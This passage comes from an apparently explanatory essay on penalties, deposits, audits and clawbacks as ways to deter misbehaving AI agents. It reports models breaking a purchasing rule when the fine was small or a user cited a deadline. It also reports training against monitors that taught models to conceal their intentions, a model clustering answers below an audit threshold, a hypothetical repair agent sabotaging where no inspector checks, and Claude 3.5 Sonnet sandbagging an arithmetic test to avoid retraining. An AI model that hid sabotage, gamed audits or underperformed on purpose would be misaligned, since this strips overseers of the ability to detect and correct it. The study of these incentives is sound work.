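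A small operator may not have that much money. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that an insurer put up the deposit in return for a premium. The insurer would lose its own money if the agent misbehaved, so it would have a reason to inspect the agent's private logs and to charge careless agents more. A customer who disputes a refused claim would also have to post a bond, and would lose it if the claim proved false. Without some rule like that, a factory could blame every breakdown on the operator and collect compensation.

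Hu and Chen prove that an agent in this scheme behaves honestly if its deposit plus the value of its future business exceeds what it could gain by cheating. The proof assumes that customers notice every loss and that whoever settles disputes never makes a mistake. Under those conditions, an agent with a $500 deposit and $1,000 of future business would not cheat for $280. But if only one offence in ten were detected, its expected loss would be $150 and cheating would be profitable.

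The threat of losing future business does not deter an agent that can start again under a new name. An operator can do this by closing one company and opening another, and software can do it even more easily because the same model can run under many identities. soniafpearson suggests making registration a condition of buying computing power and requiring each registered agent to hold capital that a court could seize. soniafpearson accepts that this would mostly affect agents already inclined to obey the law, and that setting the capital requirement too high would drive activity elsewhere. A deposit held by somebody else is a more reliable deterrent than reputation, because an operator that changes its name cannot take the deposit with it.

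No deposit is large enough to cover the worst disasters. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem, because few if any of those responsible could pay for a global catastrophe, and they might not survive it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a risk of larger ones. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely the smaller accidents are related to the larger ones, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

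Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for every large training run, before anything goes wrong. The fee would be based on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn money when their answers turned out to be more common than the other respondents predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. To keep developers from understating their own risk, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

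A fee paid in advance does not depend on catching anyone, but it encourages care only if taking care lowers the fee. Trout points out that the United States once charged nuclear plants according to their maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely. The fee Trout proposes would depend on the computing power used in training. Unless the survey also took account of each developer's precautions, the fee would mainly encourage smaller training runs.

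### Penalties that a model reads about

A fine on the operator can deter an AI agent only if the agent knows about the fine and takes it into account.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this with twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The models' instructions included an environmental rule that large purchases must come from certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

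When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still always obeyed, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so only 34% of the time and its Gemma 4 only 48%. Gemini obeyed every time when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. These differences are large, though with at most 25 trials per model and condition, small ones would mean little.

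Gemini's choices fit the inequality, because an unlikely fine of $2,400 has a lower expected cost than the value of a certain $2,400 saving. But the model began to make this calculation only when the fine was mentioned. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres in which parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. Mentioning a weak penalty may therefore work less well than simply stating the rule.

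Other information in the prompt could matter more than the fine. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed the regulation 8% of the time when told only that it existed and that the small fine applied, and 92% of the time when also told that another company had been fined. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline, none of the twelve models obeyed more than 9% of the time.

Models also respond better to a penalty when they are shown the expected payoff of each option. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how to report the factors behind an answer. When the audits depended on what a model reported, hiding the factors had the highest expected payoff; otherwise, reporting truthfully did. Models that saw the expected payoff of each report nearly always picked the best one, while those that saw only the audit rule were truthful much less often, even when truthful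 reporting had the highest payoff.

This experiment also bears on how to choose what to audit. An owner who inspects only the faults that the repairer reports gives it a reason to report fewer. In a simulation of 600 cases where the repairer always chose the report that earned it the most reward, making 10% of the auditing independent of the report brought truthful reporting to 98.4%.

Groups of agents may not be able to police one another. In a standard economics game, four players each decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. People contribute about 12 more tokens in the last round when they can pay to punish other players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that language models contributed slightly less when punishment was available. They often punished the wrong players, including the most generous ones, starting in the first round.

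These results and the bargaining game, in which large penalties nearly stopped five reasoning models from lying, suggest that a stated penalty can deter a model if the penalty is clearly larger than the gain and the model works that out. But nobody in these experiments paid a fine or lost a contract, and the models differed widely, so an operator would have to test the model it uses.

### Penalties that change the model

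A penalty in training, by contrast, can change an agent that never reads a rule, estimates its chances or cares about money.

Penalties work only on conduct that the training process catches. Suppose a hundred practice runs include sabotage. In 60 of them the repairer half shuts a valve, which the automatic inspector detects, and in 40 it changes a software setting that the inspector never checks. Penalties make the first kind rarer, while the second kind keeps earning points and becomes more common. By the end of training, the inspector may report no sabotage while the agent sabotages as many pumps as before.

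Penalising visible misconduct can teach an agent to misbehave less or to hide its misconduct better, and the training signal is the same either way. This also happens when developers penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which training against a monitor of that reasoning taught models to conceal their intentions. Developers can guard against this by keeping some checks out of the training signal and using them only to measure the result.

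Wang and colleagues also tested whether a training penalty should be large or frequent. They trained small language models on scores from another model, which could not check facts and rated confident detail more highly. When asked about studies, laws and towns that did not exist, one of the small models invented details 83% of the time before this training and 97% after it.

They then had a better judge audit some of the answers during training. An audited answer received the better judge's score, minus a fine if the first model had overrated it by too much. They varied how often they audited, and made the fines larger when audits were rarer so that the average fine stayed the same. A calculating offender who was indifferent to risk would find all these schemes equally unattractive.

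| Share of answers audited | Size of fine | How often judges preferred the trained model to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. One likely reason is that a very large fine makes the model learn mostly from a handful of examples in that round of training. More auditing also gives the model more accurate scores to learn from, but auditing 5% of answers without fines gave a result of only 68.0%, so the fines seem to account for most of the effect. The models had only one to two billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

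The researchers also tried auditing only suspicious answers, those on which two scoring models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. The trained model produced about 3.7% more answers just below that threshold than expected, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits what would happen if the model were learning to avoid the audit.

### Taking a reward back

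Evidence of sabotage often turns up after the factory has paid, and a clawback then requires the recipient to return the money. Since late 2023, for example, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on misstated accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong.

Clawback has the same weakness as a fine, because the operator may have spent the money or closed the company. The factory can avoid this by paying later. Suppose the repairer fixes ten pumps a month and the factory holds back the $500 profit on each repair for twelve months. After the first year the factory always holds $60,000, which is more than the $56,000 needed in the example of the 20 sabotaged pumps. At 10% interest the delay costs the operator $50 per repair, so the operator will ask for a higher fee. The factory would also need a bond for the first year, while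 the amount held back is still small.

A training reward is much harder to take back. Suppose the repairer's 10,000 practice runs took place in 100 batches, and the developer discovers at the end that batch 30 rewarded sabotage. Deducting the points from a record would not undo the effect, because the reward has already changed the model. The developer would have to return to a copy saved after batch 29, correct the scores and repeat the last 71 batches. That would require the saved copy, a record of which runs earned which rewards, and a scoring method that doesn't reward the same sabotage again.

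The developer cannot simply subtract batch 30's changes from the finished model, because every later batch has built on them. Any other model that learned from this one's behaviour may now behave the same way.

Training the finished model further with a penalty for half-shut valves takes fewer resources than training a new one. But the penalty applies only to the half-shut valves detected during that training, so the agent may still sabotage pumps where nobody checks.

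A model that expects such a correction can also change what it shows its developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers in the arithmetic test described earlier when it read that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. A repair agent that expected to be retrained whenever somebody found sabotage could have a similar reason to hide it.
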